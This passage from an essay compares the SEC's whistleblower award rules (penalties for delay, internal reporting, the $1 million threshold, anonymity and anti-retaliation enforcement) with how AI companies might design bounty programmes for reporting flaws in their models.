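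The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025. In July 2026 it awarded about $3.5 million to someone who had waited at least 27 months to report, including about a year after learning of the programme and hiring a lawyer. It is hard to tell why people wait, since either greed or fear of dismissal could cause the delay. An employee who is afraid needs protection more than a penalty for waiting.

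### Bypassing the employer

Employees who can earn money from a regulator may stop telling their own company about problems. *Environmental governance and whistleblower rewards* cites this concern as a reason for much of the resistance to rewards abroad, including among British regulators and Japanese lawmakers. The SEC tries to encourage internal reporting by raising the award percentage for whistleblowers who also report to their company, but it doesn't require them to.

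Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that whistleblowers in False Claims Act lawsuits had gone to their employer first in only half of the cases. They were less likely to do so at badly governed firms, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many people who bypassed their employer therefore seem to have had good reason. The study doesn't establish how many would have reported internally without a reward, so it can't rule out that rewards do some damage to well-run firms.

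In fiscal 2025 the SEC did not reduce any awards for interference with internal reporting. This is weak evidence about whether whistleblowers bypass internal reporting, because the penalty applies to people who undermine an internal system, not those who ignore it.

### What carries over to flaw reporting

A company could easily copy the presumption of a 30% award by promising the top of its published range unless it can point to a specific fault from a short list, such as a late report or a missing demonstration. If several AI companies also paid into a separate fund and an independent body decided the awards, no company would save money by downgrading a report about its own model.

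The $1 million threshold keeps small cases out of the queue, but it means a small difference in sanctions can decide whether a whistleblower receives anything. A whistleblower gets nothing from a case with exactly $1 million in sanctions, but $110,000 to $330,000 from one with $1.1 million if the SEC collects it all. Whistleblowers can't know in advance whether a case will exceed the threshold. A bounty programme can instead set its minimum by severity, which researchers can at least estimate before they report.

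The SEC's orders normally identify neither the whistleblower nor the company, and bounty programmes can offer similar protection by letting researchers use pseudonyms. Protection from retaliation is harder to copy because it depends on law. The SEC can act against employers that try to stop people from contacting it, including employers that do so by enforcing confidentiality agreements. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* reports that the SEC brought a record 11 such cases in fiscal 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI could write their non-disclosure agreements to let bounty participants take a serious, unresolved finding to a government body, which would protect researchers without making a dangerous method public.

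Bounties for most flaws can't be set as a percentage of sanctions, as SEC awards are, because nobody collects a fine when a researcher reports a flaw. Cryptocurrency projects instead base payouts on the funds at risk. Research by Heemin Lee, summarised by Chicago Booth, suggests that the threat of being reported also discourages fraud. That threat does less to prevent bugs, which are mostly accidents.

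The long wait for payment would be especially damaging in a bug bounty. A whistleblower usually has no other buyer, but someone with an iPhone exploit could take a broker's first instalment long before a final order arrived. A chance of payment as low as the SEC's would also deter more bug hunters than whistleblowers, because whistleblowers can report what they already know in a few days.
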